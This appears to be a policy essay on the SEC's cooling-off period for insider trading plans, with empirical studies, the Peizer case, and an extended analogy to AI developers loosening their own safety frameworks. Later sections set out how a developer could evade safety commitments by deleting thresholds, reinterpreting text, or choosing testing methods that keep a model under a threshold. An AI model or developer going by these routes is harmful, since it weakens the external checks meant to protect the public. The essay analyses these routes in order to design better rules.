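The table shows, in percentage points, the changes Kim and colleagues found after 1 April 2023. A missed forecast means the company's next quarterly earnings fell short of analysts' average prediction.

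| Measure | Sales under plans | Sales outside plans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over 30 days | +1.9 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Abnormal return over 180 days | +6.3 | +2.2 | +3.9 |
| Probability that a missed forecast followed | −3.4 | +2.0 | −5.4 |

The last column compares the two kinds of sale within the same quarter, so it differs slightly from a simple subtraction. This comparison is meant to remove anything that affected all insiders alike, such as a general fear of prosecution. The median plan sale was worth $334,634. On a sale of that size, a change of 6.3 points means the seller avoided about $21,000 less in losses over 180 days. The 3.9 points by which plan sales changed more than other sales amount to about $13,000.

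All the changes for plan sales are statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence is weaker for sales outside plans. The 30-day change there is significant only at the 10% level, and the rise of 2.0 points in sales before missed forecasts could easily be chance. The paper's text describes the 180-day change outside plans as insignificant, but its detailed results show it as significant at the 5% level. The discrepancy matters because a real improvement outside plans would suggest that something besides the cooling-off period was affecting insiders.

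Share prices might also fall less after plan sales simply because investors have come to trust such sales. Investors usually learn of an insider's sale from a public form a day or two later. If they now assume that a plan sale is innocent, they will react less to the news, even if the executive knows as much as before. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how strongly buying and selling moved the price on the day of the trade, before the public knew who had sold. After the change, prices moved less on days with plan sales, relative to days with other insider sales. This suggests that plan sales conveyed less private information, although the measure also depends on how easily investors could trade in the market as a whole.

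Another possibility is that some executives had no inside information but could tell from public information that their shares were overpriced. The researchers checked this by looking separately at shares that few investors were betting against, which were less likely to be obviously overpriced. Plan sales of those shares improved too. Even so, the researchers' summary for Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (2025), called the evidence of success "suggestive".

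### What the quick sellers did next

The executives most likely to have misused trading plans were those who had sold within 90 days of adopting one. Kim and colleagues found that the plan share of these insiders' sales fell by 8.6 percentage points more than that of other insiders. They made far fewer sales under plans and about the same number outside them, so they seem to have given up some sales altogether. The rule would have achieved little if they had moved their sales outside plans instead.

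Kim and colleagues conclude that insiders who had sold quickly in the past went on selling opportunistically outside plans. After the change, the 30-day abnormal return on other insiders' sales outside plans rose by 1.9 points, but it hardly moved for past quick sellers. This evidence is thin because it comes from fewer than 9,000 sales, and neither the 180-day returns nor the sales before missed forecasts differ significantly between the two groups. Also, if the most suspicious sales had moved outside plans, the past quick sellers' results there would probably have become significantly worse, but they didn't.

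### Cancelled plans

The SEC had tried to fix the weakness in the rules on termination mainly through disclosure, and the results here are less encouraging. Kim and colleagues searched quarterly and annual reports from June 2023 to June 2025 for insiders who had cancelled a plan to sell. They excluded plans that ended because the insider had left the company or the plan had run its course, and plans that the insider soon replaced, which left 311 terminations. On average, insiders cancelled a plan 213 days after adopting it, with 246 days left to run.

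After the cancellation, the shares tended to beat the market. The average abnormal return was 1.5% over 30 days, which is not statistically significant, but it reached 4.5% over 60 days, 6.8% over 90 days and 10.7% over 180 days. On average, an executive who cancelled the sale of 20,000 shares at $50 would have been $68,000 better off after 90 days than if the shares had only matched the market.

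The shares had usually been rising before the cancellation too, so there may be an innocent explanation. An executive may decide to keep shares that are going up. The law firm Wilson Sonsini had also told the SEC that some executives cancel a sale after good news to avoid seeming to profit from it. These motives could explain why cancellations follow a rise, but not why the shares kept beating the market for months afterwards. An executive who expected more good news would have had an obvious reason to cancel.

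Investors learned of a cancellation 82 days after it happened, on average, because companies only had to disclose it in their next quarterly or annual report. By then, most of the 90-day gain had usually already occurred. Only two of the 311 cancellations became public promptly. Nobody can say whether insiders now cancel plans less often than before, because companies did not have to report cancellations until 2023.

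The amendments also required insiders to report gifts of shares within two business days. Previously they could wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year, which let donors choose a past date when the price had peaked and claim a larger tax deduction. The average reporting delay fell from 55 days to five. The abnormal return over the 180 days after a gift rose by 6.5 points for gifts worth more than $1 million and by 15.4 points for those worth more than $10 million, and prices no longer tended to fall after such gifts. There was no such improvement across gifts of all sizes, most of which were worth less than $1 million. The contrast with terminations suggests that faster disclosure would help there too, as Kim and colleagues propose. However, it would not prevent terminations in the way it prevents backdating, because an executive could still cancel a plan and disclose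 it.

The amendments also required companies to report share options granted close to important news, though the SEC has now proposed to drop this requirement. The proportion of grants made around earnings announcements and regular reports fell from 13.1% to 9.3%. Kim and colleagues found no sign that companies had timed those grants favourably before the amendments, so the change in behaviour may not have prevented any abuse.

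### A study that found no decline in profits

Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025), in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, reached the much less favourable conclusion that executives' abnormal returns did not decline after the reform. They matched 158,000 sales by executives to the dates on which the executives had adopted their plans. Like Larcker and colleagues, they found that quick sales and single-trade plans had earned substantial abnormal returns before the reform. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that the reform stopped these practices.

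This contradicts the finding that sellers avoided smaller losses after 2023. The choice of years may explain part of the conflict, since Kim and colleagues' results become much weaker when they include sales from before 2021. More adoption dates would also help settle it. Kim and colleagues knew the adoption date for only about 54,000 sales, but they needed it only to measure the delay and identify quick sellers. Their main results on returns cover every sale.

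Divakaruni and colleagues suggest two reasons why returns held up. One is that executives were already policing themselves before the reform, so it had less misconduct left to remove. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the steady 30% of plan sales that still came within 90 days in 2021 and 2022, but it could still be right if most of those quick sellers knew nothing important.

The other suggestion is that opportunistic executives now trade as close to the limit as the rule allows. An executive who knows something that will stay secret for six months loses nothing by waiting three, and earlier research had suggested that insiders' information can keep its value that long. The cluster of sales just after day 90 fits this explanation, but honest executives who need money will also sell on the first permitted day. The cluster shows that the 90-day limit affects when executives sell,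 but it isn't by itself a reason to suspect them. To tell the two groups apart, researchers would have to compare returns after sales in the first few weeks after the wait with returns after later sales under the same plans.

### What the market may have lost

Some economists defend insider trading by arguing that it moves prices towards what a company is really worth. If a finance chief sells her shares knowing that revenue has collapsed, the price may drop a little before the results come out, and the next buyer will overpay by less. Restricting her trading could therefore make prices less accurate. Others expect restrictions to make prices more accurate, because outside investors have more reason to research a company when they are not competing with its executives.

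Kim and colleagues found a small loss of price efficiency. In an efficient market, nobody can predict a price's next move from its last one, so the variance, or spread, of price changes over 15 seconds should be exactly three times the variance over five seconds. The researchers measured how far the actual ratio was from the expected one, and did the same for longer intervals. For four of the five pairs of intervals, this deviation grew by 0.005 to 0.014 more after the amendments at companies where quick plan sales had been common than at companies where they had been rare. The difference was not significant for the longest pair, 15 and 30 minutes.

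A change of that size would, for example, lower a ratio from 0.90 of its ideal value to 0.89. The ratio also measures price movements over seconds and minutes, whereas an executive may know about bad results weeks or months before the company reports them. Prices could become slightly jumpier from one minute to the next and still reflect a company's prospects as well as before.

Pengfei Ye, Qingsheng Zeng and Cheng Zhang compared companies whose insiders used trading plans with companies whose insiders did not, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?* (2025). They found that the amendments had no significant effect on any of five measures of market efficiency, including the randomness of price movements, the amount of company-specific information in the price and a score for mispricing.

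The two studies may both be right. Ye and colleagues looked at plan users as a whole, while Kim and colleagues compared the most affected users with the least affected. An effect confined to some companies may not show up in an average. Ye and colleagues also offer a reason why prices might not have suffered. After the amendments, readers opened the affected companies' filings on the SEC's website more often, which may mean that outsiders were doing more research because they faced less competition from insiders. However, those filings also contained new information about trading plans, and some of the extra readers may have been looking for that.

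The studies' findings differ more plainly on who uses plans. Ye and colleagues report that more companies joined the system after the amendments and that insiders adopted more plans. In Kim and colleagues' data, 414 companies went from some plan sales to none, and only 224 went from none to some. This may be partly because Ye and colleagues count plans while Kim and colleagues count sales, and a plan need not produce a sale straight away. The later period in Kim and colleagues' data was also two quarters shorter, so a company whose insiders seldom sell was more likely to show no plan sales in it.

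Both teams' findings suggest that the companies that withdrew were the worst users of plans. Ye and colleagues found that insiders' plan sales predicted falls in the share price at companies that left, but not at companies that joined. They reasoned that the sales would not have predicted these falls if companies had left only because the new rules were a nuisance. Kim and colleagues likewise found that the improvement in plan sales came mainly from companies that reduced their use of plans. Honest executives do not seem to have suffered much, but the average plan sale could look cleaner without anyone who stayed having changed.

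One reported drawback of the reform, a fall in research and development spending at some companies, has little to do with the cooling-off period. *Insider Reporting of Gifts* (Jenkins, 2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Penn State, which found that this spending fell significantly after the reform at companies whose insiders used to give away shares on days when the price was unusually high. The researchers suggest that insiders who could no longer time their gifts so well became less willing to back risky projects. They found no such effect at companies whose insiders had sold opportunistically under trading plans.

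### Delay and disclosure in theory

A cooling-off period and advance disclosure each reduce an insider's advantage, but the economic model in *Disclosing and Cooling-Off* (Deng, Pan and colleagues, 2023) implies that the two can work against each other. The model includes an insider with private information, other informed traders, and small outside investors without private information.

In the model, if the insider doesn't have to announce his trades beforehand, a longer wait leaves small investors better off, because his information may leak out or events may overtake it before he can trade at their expense. Yang, one of the model's designers, explains in *Disclosing and cooling-off* that if the insider must announce a trade, the announcement already prevents him from earning excess returns, however long the wait. A longer wait then only hurts small investors, because his information takes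 longer to reach the price and other informed traders can exploit them in the meantime.

Disclosure doesn't always help small investors either. Announcing a trade removes a large advantage from an insider who knows a great deal. But if he knows little, the announcement mostly reassures the market that his trade is harmless, so he gets a better price and small investors are more exposed to the other informed traders.

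The American rule is closer to the model's second case than it may look. An executive has to wait for the quarterly filing in which the company discloses the new plan, so the plan is public before the first sale unless the 120-day cap ends the wait first. On the model's logic, the SEC might have protected small investors better with prompt disclosure and a shorter wait. China does something like this, requiring insiders to announce the size, reason and duration of every planned sale and then wait 15 days.

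But an American company doesn't have to disclose the price at which an insider's plan will sell shares, and the insider can still cancel the plan. Announcing a plan therefore removes less of the insider's advantage than it does in the model, which strengthens the case for a longer wait. Calculating the best number of days from the model would also require knowing how quickly information leaks in practice.

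### What caused the change

Several developments at about the same time could explain why insiders' trading changed. The amendments took effect on 27 February 2023. Two days later the authorities announced charges against Terren Peizer in the first criminal prosecution for insider trading under a trading plan. Share prices had fallen for most of 2022 and then recovered, and companies had been under pressure since 2020 to tighten their own controls. The table compares these explanations with the main results.

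| Result | 90-day wait | Companies' own controls | Peizer prosecution | Turn in the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick plan sales nearly stopped in 2023 | Explains it | Only if companies all acted at once | Could explain some of it | Doesn't explain it |
| Sales clustered just after day 90 | Explains it | Only if companies copied the rule | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it |
| Returns also rose after plan sales by insiders not known to have sold quickly | Doesn't explain it | Could explain it | Could explain it | Could explain it |
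| Returns also rose after sales outside plans | Doesn't explain it directly | Could explain it | Could explain it | Could explain it |
| The advantage over other sales fades when the comparison starts in 2006 | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it | Could explain it |

The SEC's rule almost certainly caused the change in timing. An executive frightened by the Peizer case might wait longer before selling, but neither the case nor a rising market would give her a reason to choose day 91 over day 60 or day 150.

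The end of quick sales probably can't account for all of the 6.3-point rise in average 180-day returns. Quick sales fell by 29.4 percentage points as a share of plan sales. If nothing else had changed, returns on quick sales would have had to be about 21 points lower than on slower sales to produce that rise (6.3 divided by 0.294). With the 58% figure for the earlier share of quick sales, the gap would still have to be about 11 points. Either gap would be very large, given that the average 180-day abnormal return across all insiders' sales in the study was −0.6%.

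The results for insiders who had not previously sold quickly support the same conclusion. A 90-day minimum should hardly have affected them, because they were already waiting that long. Yet the 180-day return after their plan sales rose by 10.6 points, compared with 6.1 points for past quick sellers. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, and some of the apparently patient insiders may have sold quickly without disclosing the date. But there is no sign that the improvement was greater among the people the delay restricted most. Some of it could come from the SEC's other changes, such as the limit on single-trade plans or the requirement that executives certify they have no material nonpublic information.

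The market's recovery is the most serious complication for the return figures. Abnormal returns subtract the movement of a market index, but this doesn't fully remove the market's effect if companies whose insiders use plans tend to rise and fall differently from the index. The S&P 500 fell by about 25% between January and October 2022, and those months made up a large part of the earlier period. When Kim and colleagues repeated their tests without sales from those months, the improvement in returns remained, but the fall in plan sales before missed forecasts shrank from 3.4 points to 1.2 and was no longer significant. Dropping those sales removes only part of the problem, because the 180 days after a sale in late 2021 ran well into 2022.

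The researchers then extended the comparison back to 2006, to cover almost 800,000 sales. Over 180 days, returns after plan sales still rose by 3.2 points following the amendments, but returns after other sales rose by 2.4 points. In a separate comparison within each quarter, returns after plan sales rose by only 0.6 points more than returns after other sales, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The difference in sales before missed forecasts also disappeared, but a small advantage remained over 30 days, significant only at the 10% level.

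The claim that plan sales improved more than other sales depends heavily on whether 2021 and 2022 are a fair baseline, and those years were unusual. In the longer history before the amendments, shares did about 1.5 points better over the 180 days after plan sales than after other insider sales, but in the two years or so just before the amendments they did 2.0 points worse. Executives may have been abusing plans more than usual then, which would make those years a fair baseline. Or the falling market may have hit their companies harder than the index, which would exaggerate the rule's effect. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

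The Peizer prosecution could have made executives more careful inside and outside plans, so it fits the general rise in returns better than the cooling-off period does. Because it concerned a trading plan, it might have had a larger effect on plan sales. Kim and colleagues accept that they can't separate its effect from that of the amendments, which came only days earlier. Their best evidence for the rule is that it almost eliminated plan sales within 90 days of adoption, which had been followed by clearly worse returns than sales made after a longer wait.

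*Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform* (Honigsberg and Jackson, 2026) puts more weight on companies' own controls. A survey published in 2000 found that more than 90% of public companies had a formal insider trading policy. Many companies require executives to get a lawyer's approval before adopting, changing or cancelling a plan, and forbid them to trade around the end of a quarter regardless of what they know. From 2020, companies had repeated reasons to review these policies. In 2021, for example, the SEC sued Matthew Panuwat, who had allegedly bought shares in a rival drug company after learning that his employer was about to be taken over. The court let the case go ahead partly because his employer's policy forbade such trades. Law firms told clients to check their policies, and in November 2022 Morrison & Foerster advised companies to adopt cooling-off periods before the SEC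 required them.

This explanation fits some of the results well. At companies where quick sales had been common, plan sales improved significantly more than other sales on all three measures, but at the remaining companies they did not. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the amendments worked best where controls had been weak. Honigsberg and Jackson reply that those companies also had the most room to strengthen their controls. Over 180 days, though, plan sales gained 8.5 points on other sales in the first group and 7.0 in the second, so the two groups differ less than this suggests. The 7.0 figure is too uncertain to rule out chance.

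Honigsberg and Jackson show what lawyers advised, but not whether companies followed the advice. If many companies had followed it in 2021 or 2022, quick sales should have declined gradually. Instead, they held steady until the rule took effect and then collapsed, so most companies with weak controls seem to have waited until the rule forced them to change. Researchers could test this explanation more directly by comparing companies that tightened their policies beyond the SEC's minimum with companies that only met it.

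Honigsberg and Jackson call the two explanations "complementary", because the amendments may have worked by prompting companies to improve their own checks. It makes little difference to investors whether an executive waited because of the SEC or because of her company's lawyer, but it matters more to anyone who wants to copy the rule. A 90-day delay might achieve less without lawyers who approve each plan than it did at American public companies.

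## Would waiting take away an AI developer's advantage?

Suppose an executive owns 10,000 shares at $100 each and learns that bad results will bring the price down to $80. If she sells before the results come out, she avoids a loss of $200,000. A cooling-off period that lasts until the results are public removes her whole advantage, because buyers will then offer only $80. The SEC (2022) wanted a "separation in time" between plan and trade for this reason.

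A looser safety threshold remains valuable to the developer after the test results are public. In the earlier example, a threshold of 70% lets the developer sell a model that scored 58% on the biology test, whether or not anyone has read the score. The executive's advantage depends on buyers not knowing the bad news. Once the news reaches the stock market, traders lower the price, and she loses her advantage even if no one objects to her sale. Publishing a test result doesn't automatically remove the developer's advantage, because that advantage comes from a permission the developer has given itself.

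Delay therefore has to constrain a developer in other ways. It can postpone the launch and give people time to object while the old text still applies. Secrecy helps a developer avoid objections, so publication removes that advantage, but only if customers, employees or legislators respond.

This difference also affects how long the wait should be. In the model that Yang helped design, a long wait is unnecessary because announcing a share trade already removes the insider's advantage. That reasoning doesn't carry over to a developer that announces a looser threshold, because the developer can still benefit from it.

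Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy provides a little evidence about how developers respond to objections. Within 37 days, Anthropic had clarified two points that readers found unclear, so ninety days would probably be long enough for outsiders to study a new framework and for the developer to answer them. But Anthropic said neither clarification significantly changed the policy's substance, and none of the three updates it logged by the end of May restored the promise to pause. Critics might have had more influence before the rewrite took effect, when Anthropic could still have withdrawn it without reversing a policy already in force.

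### How much launch time a delay costs

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when a delay would change a developer's decision. Day 0 is the day a looser rule is announced, and the rule takes effect on day *N*. The new AI model is ready on day *r*, and the safeguards that the old rule requires take *s* more days.

A developer that complies with the old rule launches on day *r* + *s*. One that relies on the looser rule must wait until the model is ready and the rule is in effect, so it launches on the later of *r* and *N*. A developer that cares only about speed picks the course with the earlier date. The table sets *N* at 90. Its last row is the biology example, in which the developer amends its framework on 5 June, plans to launch on 1 July and could have the stricter safeguards ready by 5 October.

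| Model ready (*r*) | Further days for safeguards (*s*) | Launch if it complies | Launch under the looser rule | Faster course | Launch delay caused by the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 60 | Day 80 | Day 90 | Comply | 60 days |
| Day 20 | 200 | Day 220 | Day 90 | Loosen | 70 days |
| Day 100 | 60 | Day 160 | Day 100 | Loosen | None |
| Day 26 | 96 | Day 122 | Day 90 | Loosen | 64 days |

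Without a cooling-off period, all four developers would loosen the rule and launch as soon as the model was ready. A cooling-off period makes keeping the promise the better choice for the developer in the first row, since it can install the safeguards ten days before the looser rule takes effect. The developer in the second row still loosens the rule, launching 70 days later than it would have without the wait but 130 days sooner than if it had complied.

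The wait therefore stops a loosening only when *r* + *s* is less than *N*, that is, when the developer could finish the old safeguards before the looser rule took effect. Stopping the developer in the second row would require a wait of more than 220 days, which would also delay an honest correction by more than seven months. This limitation is serious because developers have the most reason to escape the safeguards that take longest to install, and a 90-day wait protects those least.

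Anthropic's old policy contained requirements of both kinds. One was the affirmative case, a written argument about a model's risks. Anthropic published a separate assessment of Mythos Preview's alignment risks 42 days after staff began using the model. If an affirmative case would have taken about as long, a developer facing a 90-day wait would have done better to write it than to abolish the requirement. The other was security against foreign states, which is much harder to achieve. Williams and Freund report Karnofsky's claim that Security Level 5, on a scale drawn up by the research organization RAND, isn't currently possible. No practical wait would persuade a developer to meet such a standard instead of dropping it.

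Objections can make a cooling-off period more effective than it appears in the table. Suppose that each day's delay costs the developer in the biology example $1 million, and that loosening the threshold would cost it $50 million in lost customers and staff. Without a cooling-off period, loosening saves 96 days, or $96 million, so the developer goes ahead despite the objections. With one, loosening saves only 32 days, or $32 million, so the developer complies. Neither the cooling-off period nor the objections would have been enough alone. The $50 million is a guess, and the wait might raise or lower it, because critics would have 90 days to organize but the public might lose interest by launch day.

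A developer that intends to comply may still announce a looser rule in case it needs one. In the first row, suppose the safeguards take 100 days instead of 60. A developer that complied would then launch on day 120, but one with a looser rule already pending could launch on day 90. Unless objections would harm it, a developer has good reason to publish the amendment even if it hopes not to use it.

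The delay gives developers a reason to loosen their rules early. In the third row, the wait ends before the model is ready, so it doesn't hold up the launch. Executives' sales now cluster just after day 90, so developers would probably adapt too, and would tend to loosen their rules about three months before a launch instead of in the final two weeks.

The SEC wants executives to commit early, because an executive who signs a plan long before the results come out is less likely to know what they will be. This reasoning applies only partly to AI. A developer can often predict a model's capabilities before training it, so announcing a looser safety commitment 100 days before the model is ready may still reflect private knowledge. Loosening a commitment early is still better than doing so late, because the developer knows less about the finished model and outsiders have time to respond before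 the launch.

### When outsiders learn about the model

American companies must file their quarterly results within 40 or 45 days of the end of the quarter, depending on their filing status. The finance chief who saw poor figures on 24 March could therefore expect them to be public by 15 May at the latest. Because of these deadlines, the SEC could set a waiting period that would usually end after the results were out. The good-faith condition also discourages her from getting the company to change the timing of its news. An AI developer decides both when to loosen its framework and when to reveal its model, and it has no comparable filing deadline.

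Claude Mythos Preview shows how much depends on the developer's choice. Anthropic's staff had the model for 42 days before the company published the system card on 7 April 2026, and the company had private knowledge of it even earlier, during training. Anthropic says that in tests the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Some outsiders also learned about the model before the public did, because Anthropic had given it to external groups, including government organizations, for testing.

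A 14-day wait after Anthropic's February rewrite would have ended on 10 March, and a 30-day wait on 26 March, both before the public knew any of this. A 90-day wait would have ended on 25 May, giving outsiders 48 days to compare the new rules with what the model could do.

But the gap could easily have been longer. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. If Anthropic had waited for a general release to publish the card, 90 days might not have been enough. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra's cyber capabilities sooner, one day after reaching that conclusion and 27 days before releasing the model. Two models are too few to show what is typical, and in both cases the developer picked the date.

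Anthropic's closest equivalent to a public calendar is its Risk Reports, which come only every three to six months. When Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card, the most capable model in its latest Risk Report was still Claude Opus 4.6. If reports are six months apart, a 90-day wait could start just after one report and end three months before the next. Williams and Freund compare the contents of these reports with the quarterly reports on catastrophic risk that California's SB 53 requires. A quarterly legal deadline is closer to the reporting schedule the SEC could use, but it would help outside critics only if they could read the reports.

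The translated rule described earlier makes up for the missing calendar by requiring the developer to wait until at least 30 days after it publishes its evaluations. If it publishes them on day *d*, then *N* becomes the later of 90 and *d* + 30. To use the looser rule on day 90, the developer must publish by day 60. If it keeps the results secret until day 150, it can't use the looser rule until day 180. The developer still chooses when to publish, but each day it waits after day 60 delays a launch under the looser rule by a day.

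This gives the developer a reason to publish early, and early results may be wrong. Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. The model had also reached the top of many objectively scored tests, so the company had to rely partly on trends and on what its staff reported. If a developer published too soon, its figures might make a dangerous model look harmless, and critics would have little to object to. The rule could restart the 30 days whenever the developer made a serious correction, though this would also lengthen the wait for honest developers.

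### Cancelling a plan and cancelling a promise

An executive can cancel a trading plan at once because cancelling gives her no new permission to trade. The plan provided a defence for trades she might otherwise have had to justify in court. After cancelling, she will generally make no more trades under a plan, so the SEC expected that the defence would not come up. She can still gain by keeping shares that are about to rise, though she doesn't sell anything to a buyer who lacks the news. The returns that Kim and colleagues measured after cancellations suggest that some executives do gain this way.

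A safety commitment restricts the developer, so cancelling it lets the developer do something it could not do before. If a regulator copied the SEC's treatment of termination along with the rest of the rule, a developer could avoid the wait by deleting a threshold instead of raising it. In the biology example, raising the threshold from 50% to 70% would take effect after 90 days, but deleting it would take effect immediately. The cooling-off period must therefore also apply when a developer deletes a threshold or withdraws a whole framework.

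Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite included deletions of this kind. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the risks the framework covers, and cut all references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy, but suggest that Anthropic may have decided these risks were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. The old policy had listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment, so deleting them removed few obligations. Still, the deletion took effect on the day Anthropic's staff got a model that proved exceptionally good at cyber attacks. If the old policy had contained a firm cyber threshold, deleting it would have been the quickest way to release that model widely, though Anthropic chose to restrict the model.

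A developer could also avoid the wait by giving a commitment an expiry date, after which it would be free of the commitment. An executive whose trading plan runs out must adopt another and wait again if she wants the defence for later sales. A cooling-off rule for developers would need to treat expiry as a loosening and keep the commitment in force until the developer had given 90 days' notice that it would not renew it.

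### Reinterpreting the text

A developer can avoid the wait by reading its framework more generously instead of amending it. In the launch model, it can then release its AI model as soon as it is ready, on day *r*. If the AI model is ready on day 20, reinterpreting the old rule allows release 70 days sooner than amending the rule and waiting until day 90. A longer cooling-off period would make reinterpretation more attractive.

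Something close to this happened in 2024, when Anthropic replaced its placeholder autonomy tasks without the amendment that its policy arguably required. The tasks were meant to show whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic itself disclosed the change, rewrote the ambiguous passage and said that it would try to clarify such passages in advance. The change looks like an honest improvement, but a less scrupulous developer could use the same freedom to switch to an easier test.

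How staff run a test can matter as much as which test they use. In the same review, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as having the model reason step by step, or letting it make several attempts and using the best one (called best-of-N). Suppose a model has a 45% chance of answering each question on the biology test correctly. With one attempt per question, it should score about 45%, which is below the 50% threshold. If staff allow two independent attempts and count a question as solved when either is right, the expected score rises to about 70% (1 − 0.55²). The developer could therefore put the same model on either side of the threshold by choosing how many attempts to allow.

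Anthropic thought its omissions were unlikely to have made it seriously underestimate its models. A regulator could still require developers to publish their testing methods as part of the framework, and treat a switch to a less demanding method as a loosening. Developers would then have to wait before weakening a test, but could strengthen one immediately.

Even the word "release" is ambiguous. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic wrote that it had decided to release the model to a small number of partners, but also wrote in a footnote that "the model has not been released". The footnote evidently referred to general release, so the two statements are compatible. But if a framework forbade a developer to release a model above some threshold, the developer could interpret "release" as general release only and supply the model to selected customers during the wait.

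A model that speeds up research benefits its developer as soon as staff can use it, even before a public launch. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company published the model's system card. A wait that applied only to public launches would not remove this benefit, so if the old rule restricted internal use, the cooling-off period would have to restrict it too.

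Clearer drafting can narrow these gaps but can't close them. The SEC based its definition of a modification on amount, price and timing, which a reader can check in the plan. Whether a model could significantly help someone make a weapon is a much less precise question. Anthropic admitted it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It applied strong safeguards anyway, which made the answer less important. A developer that does this in doubtful cases has little to gain from a generous interpretation, but it must already have the safeguards.

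### Exceptions written in advance

If a developer writes an exception into its framework early enough, the cooling-off period will have ended long before it uses the exception. Anthropic adopted its exception for cases where competitors are less careful in October 2024, so a 90-day wait would have ended on 13 January 2025. After that, Anthropic could have used the clause for any model without further notice, although it promised to press the US government to regulate if it did.

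The clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund note that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. But many readers seem to have taken the promise to pause as binding, and the company did not correct them. Ninety days' notice of the clause would have done little for people who missed the footnote or didn't understand how much depended on it. Anthropic eventually removed the promise to pause instead of invoking the clause.

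Trading plans may also contain conditions. An executive can instruct her broker to sell some shares if the price reaches $60 and more if it reaches $70. The SEC permits this because she sets the terms beforehand and can't influence the sales afterwards. Anthropic's clause differed because the company itself would have judged whether a competitor was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. An exception would be more like a price condition if it depended on a published fact, such as a competitor's own test score, or if an outside body decided whether it applied.

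The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy reduced its need for such a clause. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones only if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. A developer with a framework like this can wait for its competitors without amending the framework.

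### Loosening as a precaution

A developer can benefit from loosening its rules early without knowing that a model will reach a threshold. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that one of its models will reach the threshold in the next year, and that the required safeguards would then delay a launch by 200 days at a cost of $1 million a day. Abolishing the requirement now would save it an average of $60 million (0.3 × $200 million). If the cooling-off period ends before any such model is ready, the only drawback for the developer is the objections the change provokes. These will probably be milder than they would be later, because critics have no dangerous model to point to.

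The closest documented example is again Anthropic's rewrite, which weakened only promises about future safeguards. It isn't a clear example, because the company had no cooling-off period to avoid and gave competition as its main reason. The change also wasn't especially early, since staff began using Mythos Preview the same day. With a 90-day wait, Anthropic would have had to publish the new text by 26 November 2025 for it to take effect on 24 February.

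Loosening a commitment early does less harm than loosening it just before a launch, because outsiders learn which promises they can no longer rely on and legislators have some time to replace them with legal requirements. But a developer can foresee that strict safeguards will be expensive without knowing anything about a particular model. A delay meant to stop developers from acting on private knowledge therefore does little to restrain one that has decided the commitment is too expensive.

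A regulator could make it less rewarding to loosen rules early by tying the old rules to models instead of dates. Any model already in training when the developer announced a looser rule would stay under the old one, however long its safeguards took. The developer in the second row of the table would then have to launch on day 220, and the one in the third row on day 160, if both models were in training on the day of the announcement. However, a mistake in the old rules would bind a whole generation of models unless an independent reviewer could correct it. Developers would also have a reason to describe further training of an old model as the start of a new one, so the regulator would need access to training records to check.

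## What would make a cooling-off period enforceable

A regulator needs legal authority to inspect a developer's training records or make the developer wait. The SEC's rule is of limited help here because it doesn't order anyone to wait. An executive who sells before the cooling-off period ends only loses an affirmative defence to insider trading, which deters her because insider trading is already an offence. An AI developer that loosens its safety framework generally commits no offence, so it would lose nothing if a regulator withheld a defence.

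### United States v. Peizer

Terren Peizer was the founder and executive chairman of Ontrak, a listed healthcare company whose largest customer in 2021 was the insurer Cigna. The Justice Department's *Government’s Position with Respect to the PSR and Sentencing Factors* (2024), a memorandum to the judge, says that by early May he knew Ontrak was in serious danger of losing Cigna. He approached several brokers until he found one that did not require a cooling-off period. According to Global Relay's *Ex-CEO sentenced in first prosecution for stock sales via 10b5-1 trading plans*, an employee of that broker emailed him that waiting 30 days was "industry best practice" and that selling sooner would look improper. He adopted a plan on 10 May, began selling on the next trading day, and sold about 585,000 shares for $18.9 million.

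On Friday 13 August, Peizer telephoned Ontrak's chief negotiator, who said he expected Cigna to leave. Peizer adopted a second plan within five minutes of the call, according to the memorandum, or about an hour later, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chairman of Nevada-Based Publicly Traded Health Care Company Found Guilty*. He began selling three days later, on Monday, and received about $900,000 for 45,000 shares. Ontrak announced the loss of Cigna on 19 August, and its share price fell about 44%.

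In 2021, selling quickly did not by itself disqualify Peizer from the defence. According to the law firm O'Melveny, his lawyers argued at trial that his plan qualified for it. The jury convicted him in June 2024 of one count of securities fraud and two of insider trading. A later dispute over how much loss he had avoided shows that the defence depends on whether an executive had inside information when he adopted the plan. Peizer wanted the judge to count only the fall in price that the Cigna news had caused. The judge refused in *United States v. Peizer* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), because he could not lawfully have adopted a plan or traded while he had the information. She put the loss he had avoided at $12,711,324.

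In June 2025 the judge sentenced Peizer to 42 months in prison; prosecutors had asked for 97. Peizer appealed, arguing that the jury had not received key instructions on intent, according to Daily Journal's *Ontrak CEO cites flawed jury instructions, seeks reversal* (2025). President Trump gave him a full pardon in January 2026, Willkie's *SEC dismisses insider trading case against former healthcare CEO* (2026) reports. In March the judge dismissed the judgment and vacated the forfeiture order, according to King & Spalding (2026), the firm that defended him. In August the SEC agreed to drop its own civil case, adding that this did not necessarily reflect its position in any other case. The first criminal prosecution based solely on trading plans has therefore left no conviction in force and apparently no appeal ruling on intent.

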